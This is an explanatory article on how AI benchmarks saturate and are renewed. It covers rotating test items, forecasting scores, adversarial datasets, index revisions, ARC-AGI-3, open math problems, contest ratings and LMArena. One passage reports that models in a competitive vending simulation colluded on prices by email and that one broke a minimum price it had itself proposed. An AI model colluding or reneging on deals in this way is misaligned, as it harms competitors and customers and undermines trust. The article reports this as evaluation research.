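LiveBench covers more subjects, including mathematics, reasoning, language and data analysis. Its paper, *LiveBench*, describes questions based on recent information sources and automatic scoring, which avoids the biases of human and AI judges. The software checks most answers against a stored correct one, but coding and instruction-following tasks need other checks, according to Inspect Evals' *LiveBench*. LLM Stats' *LiveBench 20241125* reports that the organisers originally planned to add and update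 questions monthly and introduce harder versions of tasks over time.

Other projects apply the same idea to single fields. MathArena tests models on problems from mathematics competitions soon after they take place. SWE-rebench collects recent bug reports from public code repositories and uses each repository's own tests to check whether a model has fixed the bug.

### Newer items are not always harder

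LiveCodeBench saturated despite its steady supply of new problems. Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench* lists top scores of 90.5%, 89.8% and 89.5% as of 1 September 2026, and the company no longer runs the benchmark on new models because of the saturation.

The likely reason is that contest organisers write problems for people. The best human contestants improve slowly, so next year's problems will probably be about as hard as this year's. A model that solves nine in ten of the old problems without having memorised them will therefore solve about nine in ten of the new ones.

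The same thing seems to have happened with the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a yearly competition for high-school students. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, included the AIME in its Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. According to the version history in its *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the company replaced the 2024 AIME problems with the 2025 ones in August 2025. It dropped the AIME altogether only about five months later, in January 2026, along with LiveCodeBench.

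LiveBench's organisers have more control over difficulty because they design the tasks themselves. The best models scored below 70% when the benchmark was new. After a revision around the turn of 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 led with 76.2%, according to Aigazine. The organisers have since introduced LiveBench 2.0. *Google's Gemini 4 Neon Takes the LiveBench Crown From OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports a top score of 87.4% in November, with the next two models tied at 84.9%.

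Five of the seven suites in LiveBench 2.0 test agentic work, such as coding, browsing and research, which takes a model many steps to complete. The top score is higher than in 2024, although these tasks look more demanding than the short questions used then. The leading model already scores 95.6% on the browsing suite, and two models share first place on the research suite with 94.5%. LiveBench can still separate the leading models overall, but scores on some suites are close to the ceiling.

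The questions changed between these three top scores, so the scores do not measure how much models improved. Epoch AI explains that each LiveBench release fixes a set of tasks and marking rules, so only scores within one release are directly comparable. The rise does show that models have improved faster than the organisers have made the benchmark harder.

### Questions about the future

Evaluators can also ask models about events that have not happened yet, so there are no answers to leak. ForecastBench, from the Forecasting Research Institute, takes questions from prediction markets and creates others from regularly updated data, such as economic statistics. The model gives a probability for each event, and the evaluators wait to see what happens.

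A common way to mark such forecasts is the Brier score:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the forecast probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

Even a perfect forecaster can't reach a Brier score of zero when events are truly uncertain. If an event has an 80% chance of happening, the best possible forecast is 80%, and its expected score is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64, or 0.16. Models therefore won't saturate the test by getting everything right. But nobody knows the true chances, so evaluators can't tell how close the best model is to the limit, just as they can't tell how close a model's pretraining loss is to the lowest achievable value.

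Scores from different rounds of questions are also difficult to compare. Suppose every event in one round has a 90% chance of happening, and every event in the next has a 70% chance. A perfect forecaster's expected score would worsen from 0.09 to 0.21 with no loss of skill. Analysts can correct for this by estimating each question's difficulty from all the forecasts made on it, as long as some of the same forecasters take part in both rounds.

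Small differences in skill take many questions to detect. Suppose each event in a series has an 80% chance of happening, and one model forecasts 80% while another forecasts 70%. The first model's expected Brier score is better by only 0.01, but the difference on any single question is either 0.05 in its favour or 0.15 against it. Telling the two apart at the usual 95% confidence level takes about 250 independent questions, and more if several questions depend on the same election or market crash.

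The main practical drawback is the wait for results. If a question takes a year to resolve, the developer will probably have replaced the tested model by then. Questions that resolve within days avoid this delay but can't test long-range forecasting. Evaluators could get immediate results by asking new models about past events, but the models' training data might include the outcomes, and the test would then lose its main advantage.

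### Items that people write to defeat a model

Dynabench, a platform that Kiela and colleagues described in 2021, renewed its tests by asking people to write examples that a current model would get wrong. The annotators saw the model's answers as they worked. Researchers added the examples the model got wrong to the dataset, trained a better model on it and started another round.

This approach addresses the ceiling effect, because every round starts with items that the latest model gets wrong. But the test is unfair to that model. Suppose models A and B each answer 90% of ordinary questions correctly and share half of their mistakes. On a test made only of A's mistakes, A scores 0% and B scores 50%.

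Such a test can also become unrepresentative. Annotators may find strange examples that fool a model and neglect easier ones that matter in practice. *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) cites experimental evidence that collecting data this way does not necessarily make models more accurate or robust, and aims to explain why progress might stall.

### Why progress can stall after three rounds

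The theory concerns classifiers, which are models that assign each example to a category. It assumes that some classifier could correctly label the whole population, meaning all the examples that matter. In each round, developers produce a classifier with an error rate of at most ε on the current dataset. Annotators then find every example in the population that this classifier gets wrong. The next dataset gives equal weight to the original data and to each round's set of mistakes.

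At the end, all the classifiers vote on every example. The measure of success is the error rate of this majority vote on the whole population.

If developers could fit each dataset perfectly, three rounds would be enough. Each new classifier would avoid all earlier mistakes, so no two classifiers would be wrong about the same example and the majority would always be right.

Suppose instead that ε is 1% and the original data represent the population well. The first classifier gets at most 1% of examples wrong. Those mistakes make up half of the second dataset, so the second classifier can get at most 2% of them wrong without exceeding its 1% limit. Both classifiers are therefore wrong on at most 2% of 1%, or 0.02%, of the population. The same reasoning for the third classifier gives limits of 0.03% and 0.06% for the other two pairs. A majority vote fails only when at least two classifiers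 are wrong, so its error rate is at most the sum of these three limits, 0.11%.

Shirali and colleagues prove that, however many rounds there are and however the organisers weight them, the process can get stuck with an error of at least ε²/8 because the classifier forgets earlier corrections. If the dataset has ten equally weighted parts, a classifier could get 10% of any one part wrong and still meet the 1% limit, and with 100 parts it could repeat an entire earlier set of mistakes.

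The proof shows that the process can stall, but not how often. To find out, the researchers simulated it with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and SNLI, a set of sentence pairs. They used only examples that an initial classifier had labelled correctly, so a classifier with no errors on them existed. They then repeatedly trained new classifiers, giving more weight to earlier mistakes. Across 100 runs on the photographs and 50 on the sentences, the average error levelled off above zero. On the photographs, runs that started badly also tended to stay bad despite extra rounds.

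Wrong labels make matters worse. Suppose 5% of examples have random yes-or-no labels, and a classifier makes avoidable mistakes on another 1% of the population. It will disagree with about half of the random labels, or 2.5% of all examples, so about 71% of the apparent mistakes that annotators collect will come from random labels. If these apparent mistakes make up half of the next dataset, about 38% of that dataset will have random labels, compared with 5% of the original. The theory predicts this concentration whenever the share of random labels is larger than ε.

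A more elaborate design runs the three-round process three times, each time adding the mistakes of the previous group's majority vote. This reduces the guaranteed error to something proportional to ε³, but it requires nine consecutive rounds of data collection. Shirali and colleagues knew of no real project that had run more than 20 rounds.

The assumption that annotators find every mistake is generous, which strengthens the negative results and weakens the positive ones. The theory also concerns whether renewal leads developers to build better classifiers, not whether it ranks existing models correctly. Its limit on progress therefore doesn't directly apply to language models, whose developers don't normally train them on each round of a benchmark. The warning about labels still applies, because anyone who keeps only the items that strong models miss ends up with a growing share of faulty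 items and needs to check the answer keys again after each selection.

### What a lower score on a new release means

Suppose model A scored 70% on a benchmark's first release, and a newer model, B, scores 60% on the second release, which has entirely new items. The two scores alone can't show whether B is weaker than A or the new items are harder.

Running A on the second release settles the question. The table shows three possible results in logits (the log-odds units from the discussion of linking), assuming that harder items lower both models' scores by the same number of logits.

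| A's score on release 2 | Change in item difficulty | B compared with A | B's expected score on release 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | None | 0.44 logits weaker | 60% |
| 60% | 0.44 logits harder | Equal | 70% |
| 50% | 0.85 logits harder | 0.41 logits better | 78% |

In the last case, the published top score has fallen by 10 points even though the newer model is better.

The result is still subject to sampling error. With 200 items in the second release, a difference of 10 points between A and B has a standard error of about 5 points if we treat their answers as independent. The difference is only just large enough to conclude that B is better, although comparing the models item by item would usually reduce the standard error.

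Contamination can distort the estimate of difficulty if A had seen some of the first release's items. The comparison between A and B on the new items is still fair, but to measure the change in difficulty, evaluators should run a model whose training ended before either release came out.

They could instead keep some old items in the new release and test B on them. This avoids rerunning A, which its developer may have withdrawn. But the retained items must stay secret, because a leak would make the new items look harder than they are.

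### An index that replaced its own tests

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index shows how quickly scores on a renewed test can stop being comparable with older scores. On 27 October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5, which is a weighted average of nine tests. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, and GPT-6 Astra scored 57.

| Share of version 5 | Tests | Change from version 4.3 |
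|---|---|---|
| 30% | FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science | New |
| 35% | HLE-Diamond, AA-Omniscience v1.1 and the hard subset of CritPt v2 | Revised |
| 35% | AA-Briefcase, AutomationBench-AA, GDP.pdf and Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Kept, with a lower weight for GDP.pdf |

The company also removed three tests, which covered office work, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents. All nine tests are either new or changed since the January 2026 version of the index.

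Saturation explains some of the year's changes. In June, Artificial Analysis dropped IFBench, a test of following instructions, because it no longer separated the best models well enough. The company removed GPQA Diamond for the same reason in September. It had held back changes to keep the index stable during major model launches, but decided progress had become too fast to wait for version 5.

Tests with private questions or answers now make up 60% of the index, up from 40% in September and 20% in June. The company says it made this change so that developers would find it harder to tune their models to the tests. The ARC-AGI-2 results showed that private tests can still saturate, and outsiders can't check private answer keys for mistakes. The company partly makes up for this by publishing a sample of AA-Omniscience questions, adjusted so that models do about as well on it as on the private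 set.

Each major revision changed the scores of models that had not changed. The scores below come from two of these revisions. *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens* gives the scores from late 2025, and The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked in* gives those from January 2026. Artificial Analysis published the May scores shortly before its June revision.

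| Model | Revision | Score before | Score after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.0 to 4.0 (January 2026) | 73 | 48 | −25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.0 to 4.0 (January 2026) | 70 | 49 | −21 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.0 to 4.1 (June 2026) | 61.4 | 56 | −5.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0 to 4.1 (June 2026) | 60.2 | 55 | −5.2 |

In June, the two leading models lost almost the same number of points, so adding about 5 to a new score approximates the old one. The same approach doesn't work for January, because Gemini 3 Pro lost four more points than Claude Opus 4.5 and fell behind it. Which of the two ranked higher therefore depended on the choice of tests.

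The top score fell from 73 in late 2025 to 58 in October 2026 because the test version changed, not because AI got worse. The lower score shows that the replacements restored some headroom. The top score on version 4.0 rose from 50 in January to 61.4 in May, so that headroom may not last long.

Scores can change even when the questions stay the same. In August, Artificial Analysis reported slightly higher scores after it improved the grading, which relies partly on AI models. It has since regraded every model's CritPt answers with a more robust grader.

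Version 5 also widened the apparent gap between open-weight and proprietary models. The best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader on version 4.3 and is 12 points behind on version 5. Moonshot had announced this model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, but had not yet released its weights. Kimi's largest deficits are on HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, neither of which is private, so the wider gap is weak evidence that open-weight models did well on the old tests only because their developers had tuned them to public questions.

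Part of the wider gap probably comes from removing easy items. CritPt v2 has 70 research-level physics problems, but the index now counts only 40. Artificial Analysis left out the 30 that seven frontier models all solved in each of five attempts. GPT-6 Astra scores 72% on the remaining problems and Kimi scores 45%, a gap of 27 points. If both models can solve the other 30, their scores on the full set would be about 84% and 69%, a gap of 15 points. The shorter test separates these models better, even though Kimi is no further behind in physics than before.

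Like Dynabench's, this selection depends on what current models get wrong. It is less unfair to any one model, because a problem stayed in the test if any of the seven models failed it even once. The remaining problems may still include a disproportionate number of faulty ones.

Artificial Analysis measured the effect of revising AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. It removed saturated and previously published questions, corrected others and added new ones. Models scored an average of 2 points lower on the revised test, with a median drop of 0.6 points. The new version is about as hard as the old one for a typical model, but the company advises against directly comparing scores from the two versions.

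To follow progress over time, the company launched a separate Progress Index alongside version 5. According to Artificial Analysis, it uses item response theory to put models released years apart on one scale. The progress charts in its *AI Trends* now use this index, while the Intelligence Index still ranks the current leaders. Separating the two is sensible because tests hard enough to rank today's models have to be replaced as models improve, while tracking progress requires a stable scale. The scale will stay consistent only if the company keeps running some of the same models on both the old tests and their replacements.

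## Open-ended environments, unsolved problems and contests

Replacing a test's items every few months is expensive, and the new items can saturate as quickly as the old ones, so some test designers have looked for tests with no top score. An agent can nearly always finish a game in fewer moves or earn more money in a simulated business. Mathematicians have a large stock of unsolved problems, and a contest gets harder whenever the opponents improve. These designs still have limits, but the limits are often harder to spot than a score of 100%.

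### Counting moves in unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, the interactive successor to the ARC-AGI grid puzzles, consists of 135 small games without instructions. The player has to work out what the controls do and what the goal is, then complete increasingly difficult levels. The score depends on how many actions the player needs, so it can still distinguish between agents that all finish the games.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the rule for each completed level:

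level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

An agent that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline scores 25% on that level. Reasoning steps and tool calls don't count as actions. Each level's weight equals its number, so an agent that completes only the first four of five levels can score at most 10/15, or 66.7%, on that game. The total score is the average across all games.

However, a level score can't exceed 1.15, which an agent reaches by using about 7% fewer actions than the human baseline, so an agent that uses half as many actions scores no higher. The total score can't exceed 100%.

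GPT-6 Astra is already well beyond this cap. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used an average of 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline and beat it on 96% of levels. Frontier systems had scored below 1% when the benchmark launched in March 2026.

That result came from a setup that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests. The standard setup preserves only the notes the model writes down. The table compares results from the two setups at each level of reasoning effort.

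| Reasoning effort | Score, standard setup | Score, reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With its reasoning preserved, the model scores so close to the maximum that the test hardly separates the effort levels. The standard setup still separates most of them, but it partly measures how well a model takes notes. GPT-6.2 Astra has since reached 70.3% in the standard setup and 100% with its reasoning preserved.

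In the standard setup, the model also scored twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort. ARC Prize reports one score per setting, so it isn't clear how much of this difference is chance. Repeating the runs would be expensive, since each one cost about $17,000 to $50,000.

### What the human baseline means

The human baseline comes from 458 members of the public, who played each game once. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it. ARC Prize originally used the second-best player but found that one lucky run could set an unreasonable standard, according to its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. At the same time, it raised the cap on level scores from 100% to 115% so that a single poor level would lower the overall score less. Together, the changes raised scores by about half a percentage point.

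ARC Prize describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, which means that at least two people beat each one. But only 145 of the 342 human attempts (42%) on the 25 public games succeeded, and on two of the games, only two people succeeded. The baseline for the later levels also comes from people good enough to reach them, so a score of 100% is well above what an average participant would get.

ARC Prize also states that an AI system with a score of 100% has matched the human baseline on every level, but its scoring formula allows exceptions. An agent that earns 1.15 on each of the first four levels of a five-level game can take about 20% more actions than the baseline on the last level and still score 100% for the game.

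ARC Prize could restore some headroom by publishing uncapped action counts, though these would still have a limit because every level has a shortest solution. The organisation acknowledges that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and it is looking into ways to test open-ended innovation.

### A long game and a simulated business

NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, comes closer to being open-ended. It generates a new dungeon for each run, a character's death is permanent, and a win can take tens of thousands of moves. The game's score is a poor measure of progress, because a player can raise it without getting closer to winning.

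*BALROG* (Paglieri et al., 2024) instead used records of human games to score an agent by how often people who had reached the same depth and experience level went on to win. The best model at the time averaged about 1.5%. The scale ends at winning the game, but it leaves weaker agents a lot of room to improve. Its main weakness is luck, because one dangerous monster near the start can end a capable agent's run. Evaluators therefore need many runs to estimate an agent's ability.

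In Vending-Bench 2, from the testing company Andon Labs, an agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. It orders stock, sets prices, negotiates with suppliers, and handles late deliveries and refund requests. According to Epoch AI, the score is the agent's final bank balance in dollars, averaged over five runs.

Andon Labs designed the test to have no ceiling. An agent could in theory persuade suppliers to give it extremely valuable goods for free. But the test lasts one year and equations determine how much customers buy, so there is probably a highest realistic balance, though nobody knows what it is. As a target for comparison rather than an upper limit, Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy could make about $63,000. The estimate assumes that the agent sells the most profitable products that earlier models found and negotiates half-price supplies.

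Five runs is a small sample when results vary this much. Suppose a model ends four runs with $10,000 and one with $500 because it forgot an order and never recovered. The average is $8,100, with a standard error of $1,900, so a rival with an average of $10,000 might be no better. According to The Decoder, every model in the original version of the test had some runs that went off course, for example because the agent wrongly believed a delivery had arrived. Reporting the worst run or the share of failed runs alongside the average would help distinguish an unreliable agent from a mediocre one with the same average.

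A competitive version of Vending-Bench puts several models in the same market. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. The models began coordinating prices by email, but GPT-5.6 Sol soon undercut a minimum price it had suggested itself. Each model's balance depends on how its rivals behave. A price war, for example, could lower every balance without any model being less capable, so these results aren't comparable with those of an agent that runs its business alone.

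### Paid freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on work that clients paid for instead of a simulation. It uses 240 completed freelance projects in fields such as design, architecture, video and data analysis. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators then judge whether a reasonable client would consider its work at least as good as the professional's.

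The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the index launched in October 2025. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. With 240 projects, the standard error of the top score is about 3 percentage points, so the 20-point lead is far too large to be sampling error.

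This score has a maximum of 100%, and the top score may approach it soon. It rose by 3.3 logits (units of log-odds) in 13 months, and another rise of that size would bring it to about 95%. Real projects vary more than exam questions, and the last few projects may be unusually hard, so progress could well slow before the score reaches that level.

The yes-or-no mark also limits the test, because a building plan slightly better than the professional's gets the same mark as one that is far better. To distinguish between agents above the human level, evaluators would have to compare the agents' work directly. The original paper also includes such comparisons, which it converts into chess-style ratings.

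### Problems without known answers

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems with known answers. But a pre-release version of the same model solved only 3% of the problems in a test that mathematicians built from open questions.

*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes a test of whether AI models can solve open mathematical problems. The twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised hundreds of problems, which Bloom collects on a website. For the test, Bloom chose 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026 and whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. To solve one, a model must prove or disprove it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

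Five models each got one attempt per conjecture, with no internet access and a budget of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures. The other four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, resolved none.

A lead of two to nothing is no evidence under the usual item-by-item comparison, because if two models were equally good, two disagreements would both favor the same model half the time. Repeated attempts provide more evidence. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all six of its attempts at one of the two conjectures and all four at the other, though some of those attempts used different settings. The other four models made a total of eight attempts at the two conjectures, and all eight failed. If each of those eight attempts had at least a 50% chance of success, all of them would fail less than 1% of the time.

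Most of the test provides no information yet. In further attempts, some with larger budgets, GPT-6 Astra resolved three more conjectures. Adamczewski and Bloom also tried 56 of the remaining 63 two to five times each, and all 172 attempts failed. These conjectures leave plenty of room for progress, but the results can't show which of them are close to being resolved.

The score also depends on the budget. GPT-6 Astra disproved a conjecture from 1931, probably the oldest open problem that Erdős posed, but this cost $405. That was over the $300 limit, so the result doesn't count towards the 3%. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the main test of that model. A fixed budget makes today's models comparable, but $300 will probably buy more computation over the years, so a rising score will partly reflect cheaper computing.

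### Why a solved problem can serve only once

The solution to an open problem can't have leaked, because nobody has a complete one. Once someone publishes a solution, later models may learn it in training. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes another set, FrontierMath: Open Problems, which had grown to 50 problems by July 2026. Epoch AI says it retires each problem after a model or a person solves it, and it doesn't publish percentage scores for individual models.

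A retired problem is still a fair test for older models if their training ended before the solution appeared and they can't search the web. For newer models, Adamczewski and Bloom suggest leaving out every conjecture resolved before a model's training ended and comparing all the models on the rest. The newest model in the comparison then determines how many conjectures remain, as with dated programming problems.

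Retiring problems also makes the set harder over time, because the easier ones are solved first. Suppose the best model solves 30 of 100 open problems in the first year, and a better model solves 20 of the remaining 70 in the second. The success rate falls from 30% to 29%, even though the second model could probably have solved about 50 of the original 100. The total number of solved problems avoids this misleading decline, but it combines the achievements of all the models and their users, so it doesn't rank the models.

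Credit for a solution can also be hard to assign. In August 2026, Epoch AI credited humans with solving one problem from its set because the solvers could not separate their own ideas from the AI's. A month later, it introduced the label "human + AI" for cases in which AI was instrumental but did not work alone, and relabelled several earlier solutions. It suggests counting these as AI solutions in analyses that allow only two categories. The number of problems that AI had solved therefore rose partly because the definition changed.

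### Nobody knows the difficulty beforehand

Evaluators can estimate the difficulty of an ordinary test item from earlier answers or by timing a person who solves it. Neither method works for an unsolved problem. Fame might seem a reasonable substitute, because a famous problem has usually defeated many people.

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) tested this by ranking open problems by how often mathematicians mention them in paper titles and abstracts. AI systems, or people with a lot of help from them, have recently solved dozens of such problems, including the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. The table shows how many problems at each rank had been solved since May.

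| Rank of the problem | Solved since May 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 50% |
| 11–30 | 4 | 20% |
| 31–100 | 23 | 33% |
| 101–300 | 63 | 32% |

More famous problems weren't consistently harder. Binder suggests that luck, or extra effort on the best-known problems, may explain the high share among the top ten. Between 1975 and 2025, people also solved problems at a similar rate at every rank, about 1% a year.

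Without a measure of difficulty, a success rate mostly reflects which problems were chosen. In October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given to a model, or 9%. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) contrasts this with a rate of 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement. The lower rate hardly means that the model got worse. By OpenAI's count, 63% of the new results were full solutions and another 27% were special cases, so the model fully solved about 6% of the problems it was given.

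Publishing the number of problems attempted is still better than announcing only the successes, which is why Epoch AI calls its set a "denominator". If the list of problems is fixed before the test, a laboratory can't quietly leave out its failures.

Some of the problems may have no solution that the test would accept, for example because they ask for an object that doesn't exist. Epoch AI estimates that this affects between 10% and 40% of its set, so the highest possible score is between 60% and 90%. In September 2026, it removed one problem because it was no longer confident that a counterexample small enough to check existed. FrontierMath Erdős largely avoids this difficulty by accepting a disproof as well as a proof.

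### When the graders become the ceiling

Evaluators can set a problem they can't solve, but they still have to recognise a correct solution. Three ways of recognising one have different weaknesses.

Formal proof is the most reliable check. If Lean accepts a proof of the right statement, the evaluators don't need to understand the argument. But the test covers only mathematics that someone can state in Lean, and a model with a correct idea can fail because translating it into Lean takes too long. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that their scores may substantially underestimate mathematical ability.

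Epoch AI's other set uses custom programs to check a finished object, such as a matrix with certain properties. A model doesn't have to write a formal proof, but most open problems require a general argument and so don't fit this format. The programs can also be wrong. Epoch AI removed two problems in July 2026 because their programs would not have recognised correct solutions reliably enough.

First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, tests AI systems on problems from the contributors' own research and uses human referees to grade the submissions. The contributors have solved the problems but not published the proofs, so every problem is solvable and the answers are unlikely to have leaked. In the second round, four AI systems produced 39 submissions on ten problems. Thirty expert referees reviewed the submissions without knowing their source, with two or three assigned to each. Submissions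 on seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade.

Referees can give credit for a nearly complete proof, which a formal checker can't. But 39 submissions needed between 78 and 117 expert reviews, and the organisers would have to repeat that work for every new group of models. A result of seven out of ten is also high for a test meant to last.

Outside mathematics, there is often no proof to check. METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, describes AI capabilities as "getting harder to measure" and includes tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review report describes two of them. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

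These results are informative because the graders are experts in this kind of work. Models also still have room to improve on these tasks, unlike on many of METR's coding tasks. If the graders had only been able to mark work "useful" or "not useful", every model would have scored zero and METR could not have detected any progress. On a finer scale, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level that METR calls "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". The bar is a minimum standard, so a design can meet it without being worth adopting.

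METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. One reason is that the standard exists only in the graders' judgement and can shift as they get used to better work. They could check for this by regrading some old designs, undated and mixed in with the new ones.

Grading will become harder if models become better than METR's staff at designing evaluations. The staff might then reject a good design because they don't see the point of it, or accept a persuasive one with a hidden flaw. The graders would have to try out each design to see whether it gives useful results, which could take months.

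### Contests turn opponents into items

In a contest, evaluators don't need to know the best possible answer, because they only record who wins. Many contests use the Elo system, which the physicist Arpad Elo developed for chess. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the chance that A wins is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

(This leaves out draws, which usually count as half a win.) The Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, has the same form on a different scale:

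P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ_A − θ_B)))

This is also Rasch's item curve, with the opponent's ability in place of the item's difficulty. A game against an opponent is therefore statistically the same as a test item, and one logit equals 400/ln 10 (about 174) Elo points.

Elo adjusts the ratings slightly after each game, by a constant K times the difference between the actual and expected result. Bradley–Terry finds the set of ratings that makes all the recorded results most probable, so the order of the games doesn't matter, which suits AI models with fixed weights.

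Because Elo's model is identical to Rasch's, contests also have the same ceiling effect as exams. If a model wins 99% of its games, its odds of winning are 99 to 1, and its rating is 400 × log₁₀(99), or about 800 points, above its opponents'. With K set to 20, another win adds 0.2 points to its Elo rating. The table shows how many games it takes to estimate a model's rating with a standard error of 50 points when the opponents' ratings are known.

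| Lead over the opponents (Elo points) | Chance of winning | Information per game | Games needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 48 |
| 200 | 76% | 0.18 | 66 |
| 400 | 91% | 0.083 | 146 |
| 800 | 99% | 0.0098 | 1,230 |
| 1,200 | 99.9% | 0.0010 | 12,100 |

A model that wins every game has no finite maximum-likelihood rating, like a model with a perfect score on an exam. The strength of the available opponents therefore limits what a contest can measure. When a stronger model enters, this limit rises without any work by the test's designers, which is the main advantage of a contest over a written test. Games between leading models remain informative as long as at least two of them are close in strength.

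A game can also become too easy to distinguish the best players. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, however many games they play. More complex games postpone this problem, and organisers can change the rules or starting positions.

Ratings from different years are comparable only if the two groups of models are linked. Otherwise, if every model improved by 300 points, win rates and ratings would stay the same. Organisers can link the groups by keeping old models in the contest, preferably a series of them. Measuring a gap of 1,600 points directly, with a standard error of 100, would take about 30,000 games. With seven intermediate models spaced 200 points apart, about 1,060 games in total would give the same precision.

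That calculation assumes that one ability determines every result. Suppose A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, each with the same probability. Bradley–Terry gives all three the same rating and predicts an even chance in each game, although every pairing has a clear favourite. Adding more opponents like B would raise A's rating without any change in A. A table of results for each pair shows cycles that a single rating can't.

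### Chess between language models

Google DeepMind and the data science platform Kaggle opened Game Arena in August 2025 with a chess tournament between eight language models. OpenAI's o3 won the final against xAI's Grok 4 by four games to none.

A player with a 47% chance of winning each game would win four in a row about 5% of the time, so the four straight wins in the final alone do little to rule out that the two models were equally strong. The organisers instead base their ranking on many games between every pair of models, which is a much better design.

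The chess games tested whether models could keep track of the board, as well as their strategy. Models wrote their moves as text and lost the game if they kept suggesting illegal ones, and some of the early matches ended this way. A rating from such games therefore combines board tracking with playing strength. Both matter, but a model could gain hundreds of points just by learning to avoid illegal moves. The models in that tournament are now far behind the frontier, so the results are mainly useful as evidence about the method.

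Specialised chess programs play far better than any person, and organisers can weaken them to almost any level, so language models could improve for a long time before they ran out of stronger opponents. Most professional work has no comparable set of opponents at calibrated skill levels.

### LMArena and its voters

LMArena, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, uses contests on ordinary questions to rate AI models. A user types any request, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. LMArena calculates the ratings from these votes with a Bradley–Terry model. Users keep bringing new questions, which constantly renews the test at little cost.

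The winner depends on a voter's judgement, however, and not on the rules of a game. If a model gives the better answer with probability *p* and voters recognise the better answer with probability *r*, the model wins a vote with probability

*rp* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *p*)

Suppose a model gives the better answer 99% of the time. Perfect voters would put it about 800 points ahead. Voters who are right 80% of the time would put it only 234 points ahead, and its lead couldn't exceed 241 points however good it became. On easy questions, where both answers seem fine, *r* may be close to 50%, and votes then provide almost no information about ability. Harder questions and more expert voters can raise the limit on the lead, but stronger opponents don't remove it.

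Voters may also prefer answers that are longer or better formatted. In 2024, LMArena introduced a correction that adds differences in length and formatting to its statistical model and estimates their effect alongside the ratings. This removes the average effect of those features, but it can't remove the effect of flattery or a confident tone unless the model includes measures of those too.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025), the best-known criticism of LMArena, found that a few large companies could test many private versions of a model and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received around a fifth of all arena data, while 83 open-weight models together had received about 30%. Developers can use this data to train models on the kinds of questions arena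 users ask. In the paper's own experiment, adding arena data to a model's training raised its win rate on a related test, Arena-Hard, from 23.5% to 49.9%.

LMArena replied that any developer could submit versions for testing before release and that it had announced this policy in 2024. It disputed the paper's count of open models and objected that the training experiment, which used a fixed set of 500 questions and an AI judge, did not show what human voters would prefer.

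The effect of private testing depends on why the versions' scores differ. Suppose 27 versions are equally good and each gets 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents. Each rating has a standard error of about 6 points, and the highest-rated version will appear about 13 points better than it is. LMArena can eliminate this advantage by calculating the published rating only from votes cast after the version is chosen.

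Fresh votes don't remove the advantage of choosing the top scorer if voters really do prefer some versions to others. If the versions' true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, choosing the top scorer of 27 gives a lasting advantage of about 38 points over the average version. The company has then found the version that arena users like best, so the rating is a fair measure of their preferences but misleads readers who take it as a measure of general ability. A developer that can test only one version doesn't get the same opportunity, even if its model is just as capable.

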